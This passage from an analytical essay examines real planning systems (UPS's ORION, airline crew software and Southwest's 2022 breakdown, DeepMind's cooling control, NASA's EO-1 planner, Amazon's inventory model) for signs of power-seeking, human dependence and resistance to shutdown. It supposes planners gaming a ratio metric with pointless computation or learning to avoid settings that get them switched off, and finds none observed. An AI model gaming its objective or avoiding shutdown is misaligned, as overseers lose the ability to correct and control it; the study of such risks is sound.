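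ORION's routes affect the inputs people give it later. Holland and colleagues report that planners used its estimates to assign packages better and rewrote base routes after seeing the routes it produced. ORION can't exploit this influence because it counts only one day's costs and its equations don't include planners.

### Cost and savings

UPS expanded the system slowly. ORION planned routes for 21 drivers in 2008, 268 in 2011, 7,150 in 2013 and 38,456 in 2015, and UPS expected to reach all 55,000 of its American drivers by the end of 2016. Preparing one route took a member of the deployment team six days on average, mostly spent on training and on correcting data and maps. For 55,000 routes, that comes to about 330,000 days of work.

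Holland and colleagues put the total cost at $295 million. By December 2015 the system had saved $320 million, and they expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver was using it. They also projected a reduction of 100 million miles a year, or about 7 miles per driver per working day. A finance group at UPS that had no stake in the project checked the savings.

UPS announced in January 2020 that ORION had saved about 100 million miles a year since its first deployment in 2012. That figure can't be right for the early years, when few drivers had ORION, but it matches the projected annual savings for the full fleet.

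Much of the saving comes from not visiting the same neighbourhood twice. In one example from Holland and colleagues, a driver's own route went to two areas twice each. ORION's route went to each once and was 30 miles shorter.

### What drivers may change

Drivers can depart from ORION's order, and UPS has publicly encouraged them to do so when they see something better. Transport Topics gives the example of a driver who is ahead of schedule and makes an extra stop in the area. Chuck Holland told Dataversity that some drivers "still beat the ORION algorithm", but he gave no figure. The 2017 paper also reports that some drivers do better, partly because of flaws in UPS's data and partly because the heuristic misses things a person would easily notice. On average, though, it found that ORION adjusted the base route better than drivers did.

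Drivers' accounts suggest less freedom in practice. *Meet ORION* (2014) comes from Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a campaigning group within the drivers' union that is openly hostile to the system. It reports that ORION sent drivers the wrong way down one-way streets and had them deliver on both sides of roads they couldn't cross. Drivers could leave the prescribed order, but the company set a target of following it 85 per cent of the time, and managers called in those who fell short. TDU advised members who received senseless instructions to tell management and then work as directed.

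If TDU is right, drivers are a weaker check on the plan than UPS's statements imply, because a driver who expects a reprimand will sometimes follow a bad route. Researchers have studied how often workers at other firms override planning software, but UPS has not published a count of overrides by its own drivers.

TDU also complains that ORION gives management new powers over drivers. That may well be true, and it is a real drawback for the drivers. But UPS acquired those powers through software that it designed and paid for, so they aren't evidence that the software seeks power. The published objective doesn't include a penalty for a driver who ignores the route, and the 85 per cent target was a management rule.

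### Rerouting during the day

Until 2020, the order of stops was fixed once the driver left the building. That January, UPS announced Dynamic Optimization, an upgrade that recalculates routes during the day as traffic, pickups and delivery orders change. Supply Chain Dive reported in 2021 that 97 per cent of the vans using ORION already had the upgrade and that UPS expected to finish the rollout that July. The upgrade saved two to four miles per driver on top of the eight saved by the original system.

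When a customer asked for a pickup, a supervisor used to phone the driver and ask for the extra stop. Now the software adds the stop and changes the route without the supervisor. Carlsmith expects pressure to take humans out of fast processes because people slow them down, although here the driver still does the work.

Since then UPS seems to have published little about ORION by name. On an undated page that cites 2024 figures, UPS claims that planning routes with AI and machine learning saves 10 to 14 miles per driver per day. That is roughly the sum of the earlier savings. UPS's *Proof Over Promises* (2026) describes a plan to embed AI "across planning, routing and execution" so that the company's network adapts to changing conditions, but it doesn't explain which changes a person would approve.

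The 2016 figure of 55,000 drivers is no longer a reliable guide to the system's size. According to UPS's *Global Reporting Initiative* report, published in March 2026, the company cut about 48,000 operational positions and closed daily operations at 93 buildings in 2025, after agreeing to carry far fewer packages for its largest customer.

### The four questions

ORION minimises the cost of one van's route on one day. The calculation doesn't include the next day's deliveries, so being in a better position then wouldn't improve its result.

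ORION chooses the order of the stops, which largely determines the arrival times, the lateness and the positions. It can't refuse a package, move it to another van or ask for a second driver. In 2017 UPS was also working on software to optimize the assignment of packages to vans, which would give a planner considerably more to choose from. As with ERCOT's reserves, the company itself would be adding those choices.

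A driver carries out the plan and can change it. Drivers and test teams have caught many bad routes, but the reported faults were wasted time, bad maps and impossible turns. Nobody has described a driver stopping a plan that would have gained ORION something it shouldn't have. Drivers improve the routes, but they can't be what prevented plans of that kind, because the program had no way to produce them.

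The model contains stops, travel times, delivery windows and prices. It represents the driver as a cost per unit of time. In 2016 UPS intended the later version to adjust the route when a driver left the prescribed order, so the deviation would become data for the next calculation.

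## Airline crew schedules: what happened when the planner could not keep up

A UPS driver can ignore a bad route and lose a few minutes. An airline that loses its crew schedule has a harder time improvising, because every flight needs a crew that is at the right airport and has legal working hours left. Southwest Airlines had this problem in December 2022, when its crew-planning software stopped being useful for several days.

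### Covering every flight once

Airlines usually plan crews in two steps, first building sequences of flights and then assigning them to named people. A duty is the set of flights that one crew works in a day. A pairing is a sequence of duties, with nights away in between, that starts and ends at the crew's home airport, called its base. A pairing must satisfy hundreds of rules on rest, connections and working hours to be legal, according to *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2020). Crews are a large airline's second-biggest cost after fuel, so small savings are worth millions of dollars.

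Suppose an airline with a base in Dallas has three flights to cover. Flight 1 goes from Dallas to Denver, flight 2 from Denver to Phoenix, and flight 3 from Phoenix back to Dallas. One crew can't fly all three without exceeding the limit on flying hours, and the rules allow four possible duties. In each, the crew spends part of the day travelling as passengers, which airlines call deadheading. Deadheading costs the airline wages and seats it could have sold.

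| Duty | Flies | Rides as passengers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flight 1 | Denver to Dallas | $3,000 |
| B | Flights 1 and 2 | Phoenix to Dallas | $5,500 |
| C | Flight 3 | Dallas to Phoenix | $3,000 |
| D | Flights 2 and 3 | Dallas to Denver, on flight 1 | $4,500 |

Only two of the 16 possible combinations of the four duties cover every flight exactly once. B and C together cost $8,500, and A and D cost $7,500, so the planner picks A and D.

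Parmentier and Meunier (2017), in *Aircraft routing and crew pairing*, write out the general problem as Air France faces it. Leaving aside two limits on how many long pairings and long days the schedule may contain, the program has to

minimise Σ cₚyₚ, where for each flight the yₚ of all the pairings that contain it add up to 1

Here yₚ is 1 if the airline uses pairing p and 0 otherwise, and cₚ is the pairing's cost in wages and hotel nights. Air France's labour agreements run to hundreds of pages, but almost none of their content appears in the formula, because the rules mostly determine which pairings are on the list.

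The problem is the number of legal pairings. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a case with 250 flights and more than five million pairings. Their own test network, from an American airline with about 4,200 flights, has over a billion.

### Writing down only the promising sequences

Solvers get round this with column generation, which means starting with a short list of pairings and adding a new one only when it could lower the total cost. (Each pairing is a column in the table of numbers that the solver works on.)

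Suppose the program starts with only duties A, B and C. Its only possible schedule is B and C, for 8,500 dollars. It calculates a shadow price for each flight, roughly what covering that flight costs with the duties on the list. Flight 1 costs 3,000 dollars using A, and flight 3 costs 3,000 using C. Flight 2 costs 2,500, the extra cost of using B instead of A. Any duty that covers flights 2 and 3 for less than 5,500 dollars would therefore be worth adding. The program searches for one and finds D at 4,500. Replacing B and C with A and D lowers the total by 1,000 dollars.

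In a real network, the search for the next pairing is a shortest-path problem. The program extends partial pairings one flight at a time and drops any that can't lead to a good result, for example because another partial pairing reaches the same point at lower cost and uses less of the crew's working time. When no pairing costs less than the sum of its flights' shadow prices, the program can stop, because no pairing left off its list could improve the result, even though it has never listed most of them.

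That guarantee applies to a relaxed problem in which the airline may use half of a pairing. No real schedule can cost less than the relaxed solution. Parmentier and Meunier's method then finds the best whole-number schedule from the pairings on the list. If the relaxed solution costs 1,000,000 euros and this schedule costs 1,000,300, a pairing that costs more than 300 euros above its flights' shadow prices can't belong to a best schedule. The program adds every pairing within that limit to the list and solves again, and the resulting schedule is provably optimal. The method solved Air France's largest cases within minutes. Aggarwal and colleagues found exact methods impractical at the scale of their American network and used heuristics to decide which pairings to generate. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on problems of this kind, still describes column generation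 as the usual approach.

### Repairing a schedule that has broken

Unlike advance planning, which begins with a blank schedule, recovery begins with crews scattered across the country, some of them nearly out of legal hours. It also has to be fast, and *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) puts the limit at a few minutes of computing because the airline still has to tell everyone about the changes.

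After a disruption, the planner's objective includes limiting changes to people's schedules as well as cost. One model in the review *Airline recovery problem under disruptions* (2024) minimises, among other things, the number of crews whose duties change. The usual remedies are to delay a crew, to fly it as passengers to where it is needed (deadheading), or to call in reserves. If no crew can legally fly, the airline cancels the flight.

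In the example, suppose the airline has chosen A and D, and snow in Denver cancels flight 1. Duty D's crew was going to ride on that flight, so both crews are still in Dallas and nobody is in place to fly flights 2 and 3. A recovery program could save flight 3 by sending one of the crews straight to Phoenix, which is duty C from the rejected plan, but only if its data show the crew in Dallas. If the records still have D's crew on its way to Denver, the program will count flights 2 and 3 as covered and do nothing about them.

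### Southwest in December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott reached Denver on 21 December. Southwest cancelled nearly all its flights there until the morning of 23 December, and nearly all its flights at Chicago Midway from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd, according to *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023), the Senate testimony of Southwest's chief operating officer. A quarter of the airline's flight crews are based at those two airports. Crews who couldn't start their three-day pairings left later flights across the network without crews.

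Southwest used separate programs to repair its flights and its crew schedules. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that a program called the Baker rearranged aircraft and passengers largely without accounting for crews. A second program, which employees called SkySolver, then looked for crews. Its solutions could conflict with the Baker's plan.

Watterson insisted that the crew software "didn't stop working". He said that cancellations came so fast, and so close to departure, that schedulers couldn't keep individual crews' records current, and without those records the software could not reassign anyone. But under questioning he said that the software "fell down, so to speak" (Senate Commerce Committee hearing transcript, 2023). Murray quotes the chief executive, Bob Jordan, as saying that the software was having to solve problems that were already in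 the past.

These accounts are consistent. The software could find crews for open flights if it had accurate data on where everyone was, but it had no good way to work through a large backlog of pairings that cancellations had already broken. Grid operators' software avoids the problem of outdated data because power stations report their condition automatically every few seconds. Southwest's crews had to phone in, and Murray says some waited on hold for hours while schedulers tracked people by hand. Rolling replanning works only if data arrive about as fast as the situation changes.

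So the schedulers fell back on pencil and paper, and the backlog grew. Murray says pilots were available throughout. Between 1,000 and 2,500 of them a day were deadheading (flying as passengers), and one did so for five days before the airline left him in Phoenix, a thousand miles from his base. On 26 December, Southwest gave up repairing the schedule and decided to shrink it. Southwest Airlines (2023) reports that it cut daily departures from a holiday peak of about 4,000 to about 1,500 for a few days while it moved crews and aircraft back into place. Normal service resumed on 30 December.

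Both witnesses had interests to protect. Watterson mainly blamed a shortage of winter equipment, while Murray blamed years of underinvestment by management. Murray also conceded that other airlines used the same crew software during the storm without trouble, which suggests the way Southwest used it mattered as much as the software itself. He added that a similar breakdown in October 2021 led to more than 2,200 cancellations.

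### The penalty

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers. The department's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023) describes the 16,900 as flights "cancelled or significantly delayed", and the union counted 16,700 cancellations.

The penalty was 30 times larger than any the department had previously imposed for consumer-protection violations. The department based it on findings that Southwest had failed to answer its phones adequately, notify passengers promptly and pay refunds on time, not on the crew software. The department closed a separate inquiry into whether the airline had scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate, without reaching a finding. Southwest denied breaking the law and settled.

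Southwest had to pay only 35 million dollars of the 140 million penalty in cash, and the rest was credit for compensating past and future passengers. By 2025 it had paid 24 million. In December the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last 11 million, crediting the airline instead for spending 112.4 million dollars on its operations centre, including on optimizers that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Southwest ranked third of ten large American carriers for punctuality and for completing its flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department attributes the improvement to Southwest's investments, though the rankings alone can't show how much came from the software rather than from extra de-icing trucks or better weather.

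### Delta in July 2024

Delta Air Lines had a similar failure after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world on 19 July 2024. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told reporters that the airline's crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes, according to FlightGlobal. CBS News' *Delta cancels hundreds more flights as fallout from CrowdStrike outage persists* (2024) reports that Delta had cancelled more than 4,500 flights by 22 July. Webster (2024) writes in *Southwest's crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta* that Delta returned to normal four days after most other airlines. Bastian put the cost at 500 million dollars, according to FLYING's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million*.

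### Dependence and resistance

Southwest's week was an accidental test of running a large airline without a working crew planner. Murray cites an estimate that the breakdown cost 820 million dollars. The storm would have been expensive anyway, but an airline that switched off its crew software without a replacement could expect heavy losses.

Carlsmith's list of signs of power-seeking includes increasing human reliance on the system, and Southwest relied heavily on its planner. The planner may have increased that reliance. Spare crews and long connections cost money, so a program that minimises cost tends to remove them, which makes the schedule harder to repair by hand. An observer who saw only the growing dependence couldn't tell this program from one that was deliberately increasing it.

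The formula shows that reliance on the pairing program is a by-product of saving money. If two schedules cost the same, the program ranks them equally, even if schedulers could repair only one of them by hand. A program that sought reliance would favour the one they could not repair, even at some extra cost. If the airline put a price on fragile connections, the pairing program would return looser schedules.

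Nothing in the accounts of the breakdown suggests resistance by the software either. Schedulers set its work aside when it stopped helping. The vendor wrote an upgrade to deal with broken pairings, and Watterson told the Senate on 9 February 2023 that it would go live the next day. Management was responsible for the years of delay that Murray complains of.

Dependence on a planner still weakens human control, because managers become reluctant to switch it off even when they suspect a fault. That reluctance would help a system that did resist shutdown, even if the system had not caused it. At Southwest, people created the dependence, and the regulator has encouraged it by crediting the airline for buying more optimizers.

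### The four questions

The pairing program minimises crew costs over a schedule that can cover a month, far longer than ORION's single day, while recovery programs look ahead only a few days. The pairing program has shown no sign of power-seeking despite its longer horizon, which counts a little against the idea that short horizons alone have kept planners harmless.

Column generation does not quite fit the idea of a fixed action menu, because the program proposes pairings that no person has listed. It still builds every pairing from the airline's own flights, under rules that people wrote. It can find an unfamiliar way to get a crew from Dallas to Phoenix and back, but it cannot hire a pilot or order a faster computer.

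Schedulers pass the plan to crews, who fly it. At Southwest, the schedulers and crews were the bottleneck, and they caught no plan that would have given the software any advantage.

The model contains flights, airports, working rules, costs and the last recorded position of each crew. It doesn't include the schedulers, so the program can't take into account how much they need the program.

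## Data-centre cooling and a research satellite: planners with no person at the controls

When Southwest's crew software fell behind, schedulers could take over with pencil and paper because people were already carrying out its plans. Two other planners sent their plans straight to machines. One has run the cooling in several Google data centres, where staff could take control at any moment. The other ran a NASA satellite that was out of contact with the ground for more than 22 hours a day. If planners have been harmless because people carry out their plans, these are good cases to check for harm.

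### From advice to control at Google

The computers in a data centre give off a lot of heat. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool the water that carries this heat away, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but lets the chillers use less, and the cheapest balance changes with the weather and the load.

In 2016, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, tested a program that recommended settings to the people running the equipment. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that the team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the program could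 avoid settings that would break operating limits.

The team switched the recommendations on and off at a live data centre. With them on, cooling took 40 per cent less energy, and the energy for everything except computing fell by 15 per cent. If the computers use 10 megawatts and the rest of the building uses 1.2, including 0.45 for cooling, the total is 11.2 megawatts, or 1.12 times what the computers use (the building's PUE). Cutting the cooling by 40 per cent would save 0.18 megawatts, which is 15 per cent of the 1.2 but only 1.6 per cent of the building's electricity.

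PUE can improve even when a data centre saves no energy, because the ratio also falls when the computers use more. If they used 12 megawatts and the rest of the building still used 1.2, PUE would drop to 1.10. A planner that could assign work to the computers might improve its score by running pointless calculations. Google's program could only recommend cooling settings, so this flaw in its objective did no harm.

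### The five-minute loop

Operators told DeepMind that the advice was useful but took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the system could do without them. The pressure to remove people that Carlsmith predicts came, in this case, from the people themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that followed:

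1. Every five minutes, a program in Google's cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. There are billions of possible combinations.
3. The program discards those with uncertain predictions and those that would break limits set by the operators. It picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
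4. A separate control system at the data centre checks the chosen settings against its own limits before passing them to the equipment.
5. If the program breaks a safety limit, or an operator ends AI control, the local system takes over and can run the cooling with ordinary hand-written rules.

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that an AI program was running the cooling at several data centres by itself. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and their commands took priority over the program's.

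The saving grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, as training data accumulated. These are Google's own figures, and they compare the system with each site's past performance, so they are not directly comparable with the 40 per cent from the on-off test. Google had also limited the new system to a narrow range of settings for safety, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range later.

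The program found strategies that surprised the staff. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, was struck that it had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. It did this with the cooling settings it already had.

### How a learned planner chooses

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar algorithm in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, which provides building-management systems, on the chillers of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

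The planner's objective was to minimize the electricity the cooling plant would use over the next 15 minutes. It could adjust 12 settings, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller (between 40 and 52 degrees Fahrenheit) and the number of pumps to run. The team and the building managers wrote 59 limits on the settings and 24 on their effects.

Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the program used the spread of their answers to measure uncertainty. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met the 59 limits. To test the other 24 limits, it added the spread to the average prediction and discarded any combination whose total exceeded a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted electricity use plus spread.

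Suppose the water may not get warmer than 45 degrees and three combinations are left to compare.

| Settings | Predicted power (kW) | Spread (kW) | Warmest water (°F) | Spread (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10 | 44.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 480 | 40 | 44.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 470 | 10 | 44.8 | 0.4 |

C uses the least power, but its water might reach 45.2 degrees, so the program rules it out. A scores 500 + 10 = 510 and B scores 480 + 40 = 520, so the program picks A, which has the lower score.

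In 5 per cent of its decisions, the program explored by subtracting the spread instead of adding it. This gives A 490 and B 440, which makes B the more likely choice. B might turn out badly, but the result would improve the networks, which the team retrained every day.

Exploring gives up some performance now for better predictions later, so it resembles better thinking, one of the instrumental goals on Carlsmith's list. But the designers fixed the exploration rate at 5 per cent, and the program did not work out for itself that knowledge would be useful. It would have kept experimenting at that rate even if the experiments had not improved its predictions.

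### What went wrong in the buildings

The learned system and Trane's rule-based controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. The team compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned system used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use complex, and it kept within its limits about as often as the old controller. It did best in cool weather with light demand, because there are few choices to make when equipment runs near full capacity.

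At first, the networks ignored the settings. The old controller had kept many of them constant, so the networks could predict electricity use quite well from the other readings alone, but those predictions were useless for choosing an action. The team checked whether a prediction moved in the right direction when they changed a single setting, and cut the sensor readings from 176 to 50. Eventually they trained only on data from days when the learned system was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

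The limits also caused problems. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Sometimes their limits contradicted one another and left the program with no permitted action. At other times the limits prohibited something sensible that the old controller did, and the team relaxed those limits.

The team also did not use the networks for slow decisions. A chiller should not switch on or off more than once in two hours, so a hand-written rule decided how many to run. The order in which chillers took turns had effects over several weeks, and the team left it out of the system. The program's horizon was short partly because long-term effects are hard to learn from a few months of data.

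The 45-degree limit applied to a sensor on the shared water pipe, and a sensor inside one chiller read 2 degrees higher. The program learned to set that chiller to 47 degrees, which produced a reading of 45 on the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the pipe sensor was right. If the pipe sensor had been reading too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water warmer than the managers wanted while the program recorded no violation. The program could not alter a sensor, but a limit on a planner still depends on accurate measurement.

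The program could not control the building until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the program broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Either company could also end AI control by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the program could resume.

There is little public evidence about how widely such systems run today. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the two trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a primary source showing that it isn't ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues' remark that the two algorithms are similar is some evidence that it is reinforcement learning. Either way, the system uses learned predictions to search over settings.

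Researchers are also developing controllers that plan further ahead. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) proposes a controller for four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. The controller repeatedly updates its plan using predictions for the next 24 hours.

### The four questions for the cooling systems

The objective is energy use, which Luo and colleagues' program counted only 15 minutes ahead. The program chooses settings for cooling equipment within ranges that people set.

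The software sends its plans straight to the equipment. Staff can stop it, but they don't approve each plan. Neither Google nor Luo and colleagues report any attempt by the software to gain resources or keep control. The lack of such reports is weaker evidence than the grid operators' record, because the companies that built these systems also wrote the accounts, while an outside monitor examines the grid operators' record.

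The model is a set of neural networks shaped by data as well as by its designers, so it could pick up an effect that nobody intended. Suppose risky settings sometimes led to a switch back to the old rules, and electricity use then rose within the same 15 minutes. Networks trained on those records would predict higher consumption for the risky settings, so the program would tend to avoid settings that got it switched off. The effect would be small over so short a horizon, and the managers wanted the program to avoid those settings anyway. Luo and colleagues' networks also took in only sensor readings and settings, so the program had no way to act on the staff or the switch.

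### A satellite that changed its own schedule

NASA launched the Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite in November 2000 for a one-year test of new instruments. At first, engineers on the ground planned several days of commands, sent them up, and waited for all the images before planning the next batch. If a volcano erupted in the meantime, the satellite kept to its old schedule.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that let the Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite analyse its own images and change its plans. In *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) explain that the software had to run on board because a satellite like EO-1 can contact the ground only about eight times a day, for ten minutes each time.

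The planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), turned goals such as photographing Mount Etna into timed activities: adjust the wheels that control the satellite's direction, turn towards the target, take the image, turn back, send the data down and clear the recorder. A second program, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), expanded the activities into detailed commands, which the satellite's original flight software carried out.

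CASPER kept a running forecast of power, recorder space, the direction the satellite was facing and which ground stations were in view. It looked for conflicts, meaning moments when the plan would break a limit, and fixed them one at a time by moving, adding or removing activities.

Suppose the satellite has 100 watts to spare. The plan includes an image that needs 60 watts from 10:00 to 10:10 and a transmission that needs 70 watts from 10:05 to 10:15. From 10:05 to 10:10 they would need 130 watts. CASPER could move the transmission to 10:10, but if the ground station drops out of view at 10:18, the last two minutes would be lost. It could use the next ground station instead, but the recorder would then stay full for longer, and a later image might not fit. CASPER keeps repairing the plan until no conflict is left.

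CASPER uses heuristic search, as ORION does, but stops once it finds a plan that works instead of looking for a better one. It uses weighted rules to choose among repairs.

CASPER had little computing power or memory. It shared about four million instructions per second with the rest of the experiment, while a desktop computer of the time could run two or three billion. A week's images alone involved about 7,800 activities, and planning them all in detail would have taken 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had only 32. Its designers therefore had it keep a rough plan for the week and fill in the details about six hours ahead.

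CASPER could have planned in more detail with more memory, so it is a good test of why a scheduling program doesn't take extra computing resources. It tracked free space on the image recorder because images used up that space. Its own memory use went into health reports, which engineers on the ground checked for software faults. CASPER's model included no activity that could increase its memory.

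### Replanning after an eruption

After each image, the satellite's software examined up to 12 of more than 220 colour bands. To find lava, it counted hot pixels in the infrared and compared them with an earlier image. If activity had increased, it created a new goal, and CASPER looked for the next pass over the target and fitted another image into the plan. If clouds covered the scene, the software could discard the image and try another target. According to Tech Briefs, analysing an image and responding took about an hour.

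On 7 May 2004, EO-1 detected heat from Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and scheduled itself to take another image several hours later, according to NASA. The software created the goal on board, but people had already decided what it could be. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* explains that the ground team had to upload each possible follow-up image before the software looked for the event that would trigger it. Scientists would have liked the satellite to keep photographing an eruption until it ended. That was hard to arrange because forecasts made two weeks ahead were off by a couple of seconds on when the satellite would pass over a target, and an image took only about eight seconds.

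### Keeping the battery charged

Before SCL passed on a command from CASPER, the planning software, it checked that the command would not pull the voltage too low and would leave a safe margin of energy in the battery. CASPER's model contained the same limits. Other dangers also had several layers of protection. For instance, if an instrument stayed on too long, an SCL rule turned it off, and the flight software would do so if SCL failed.

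EO-1's engineers wrote the battery margin in as a constraint, like the fire reserve in the village tank. SCL would have blocked a command that would drain the battery below that margin even if the satellite had nothing left to do the next day. So although the software always protected its own power supply, it was not pursuing survival, one of the instrumental goals that Carlsmith names.

The protection also covered only the dangers the engineers had listed. The software didn't guard against a processor reset, which would stop the planner just as a flat battery would. After early flight tests, the ground team reset the processor, and it restarted with the original software. The battery checks applied to commands from the planning software, not to those from people on the ground.

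A planner could also keep the battery charged without such a rule. If its objective counted a week of images and its model linked today's charge to tomorrow's images, the best plan would save some charge, just as the pump program fills the tank before the expensive hour. The planner would then also protect anything else its model linked to future images. An observer couldn't tell the two kinds of planner apart by looking at a well-charged battery, and would have to read the objective and the constraints.

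### Thirteen years in orbit

The experiment began running on the satellite in January 2004. JPL declared it validated that May and made it the satellite's main operations system in November. By August 2005 it had collected data autonomously another 3,000-plus times. The mission's annual cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL credits the software with about half of the reduction. Flight engineers used to need 67 steps to take an image, and the software reduced this to one command. JPL also claims a hundredfold increase in scientific return from tracking events such as eruptions, though that figure depends heavily on how images are valued.

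By July 2005 the software had suffered about 25 faults, four of which lost images. The most common cause was an inaccurate model of the spacecraft. In one case, the instruments received commands several seconds late, a serious delay for an eight-second image, and engineers changed the model so that the commands went out earlier. Operators' commands also caused some faults, because they could change the satellite's condition in ways the planner had not planned for.

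The ground team still uploaded the goals and could send commands during any contact. They also calculated the passes over each target and managed the spin of the wheels that turned the satellite. JPL ran the autonomous software on the image recorder's processor, separate from the main computer, so that NASA was less likely to lose the satellite if the software failed.

The software flew for a decade, according to Tech Briefs. The satellite ran out of fuel, and its operators shut it down on 30 March 2017, more than 16 years after launch, according to MIT News. They drained its energy and left it inert, according to eoPortal's *EO-1 (Earth Observing-1)*, and the battery margin didn't prevent this. Fuel isn't on JPL's list of the 22 spacecraft conditions it varied when testing the planner, so the planner probably had no way to take fewer images to make the satellite last longer.

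### Perseverance and other successors

Before EO-1, NASA's Remote Agent planner ran for a few days on the Deep Space One probe in 1999. It worked but, according to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), needed help from the ground with a problem in carrying out its plan. A later miniature satellite, IPEX, used an onboard planner based on CASPER to run its instruments for a year.

An onboard scheduler for the Mars rover Perseverance has a more limited job. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020), written before the rover landed, describes how the scheduler would use leftover time and power at the end of each Martian day to take extra measurements. It is separate from the language model that engineers have used to plan some of the rover's drives. The scheduler's designers meant it to use spare power for science, whereas a system trying to secure its own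 future might save that power for itself.

### The four questions for the satellite

CASPER was built to fit goals from scientists and onboard analysis into a rough plan for a week and a detailed plan for a few hours. It could choose among activities that engineers had defined and targets that the ground team had uploaded.

For most of each day, nobody could have stopped EO-1 from carrying out a bad plan. The satellite is therefore the clearest evidence so far against the idea that human execution of the plans explains why planners haven't sought power. People still had a large influence before and after each stretch of independent operation, because they tested each new version for weeks or months and could replace the software during a contact. But if the planner had needed a person at the controls to keep it from seeking power, there were thousands of unsupervised hours in which that could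 have shown.

Unlike the grid and delivery planners, CASPER modelled something it needed to keep running, the battery. It did not model the operators or the possibility that they might reset its processor.

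## Learned planners for stock and ride-hailing: long horizons and buying decisions

The satellite's planner looked at most a week ahead, and the programs at UPS and on the grid look ahead a day or less. Some online retailers use planners whose objective has no fixed end date and whose only job is to acquire goods. If short horizons explain why the other planners haven't sought power, these are the ones that should be expected to. Ride-hailing companies use related programs that count a driver's income for hours ahead. Both the retail and ride-hailing planners learned what to do from data.

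### Why a planner buys more than it expects to sell

Suppose a shop buys an item for 6 dollars and sells it for 20, and anything left at the end of the week is worthless. Demand is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100 units, so it averages 50. The 60th unit sells only if demand reaches 60, which happens 40 per cent of the time, so it brings in 8 dollars on average and is worth buying. The 80th unit brings in 4 dollars on average and isn't worth buying. The shop breaks even on the 70th unit, which has a 30 per cent chance of selling and so brings in 6 dollars on average.

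| Units stocked | Average sold | Average left over | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | $450 |
| 70 | 45.5 | 24.5 | $490 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | $400 |

The general rule is to stock enough that the probability of meeting all demand equals the critical ratio. This is the profit lost on a missed sale divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on a leftover unit, here 14/(14 + 6) = 0.7. The best plan throws away about a third of what it buys. The program holds extra units because demand is uncertain, though someone who saw only the full shelves might think it was hoarding. Grid operators keep spare generating capacity for a similar reason.

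A longer horizon can increase the best stock level further. If leftover items don't spoil, each one saves the shop from buying another next week, so the only loss is from spending 6 dollars a week early. Suppose storage is free and a dollar next week is worth 99 cents today. The loss on each leftover then falls to 6 cents, the critical ratio rises to 14/14.06, and the shop should stock more than 99 units. Carlsmith lists gaining more resources as an instrumental goal, and a stock planner does assign value to goods only because they allow later sales.

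### Amazon's buying program

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes a program developed at Amazon that decides how much of each product to order. A neural network takes in the number of units in the warehouse and on the way, the program's past orders, past sales and page views, the price and cost, the brand, and the time until the next public holiday. It outputs the quantity to order.

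The score for one product in week t is

Rₜ = pₜ × min(Dₜ, Iₜ) − cₜaₜ

where pₜ is the selling price, Dₜ is demand, Iₜ is the stock available, cₜ is the purchase cost and aₜ is the quantity ordered. The program can't sell more than it has, which is why the formula takes the smaller of demand and stock. The objective is the sum of these scores over all products and all future weeks, with each week's score multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every week of delay.

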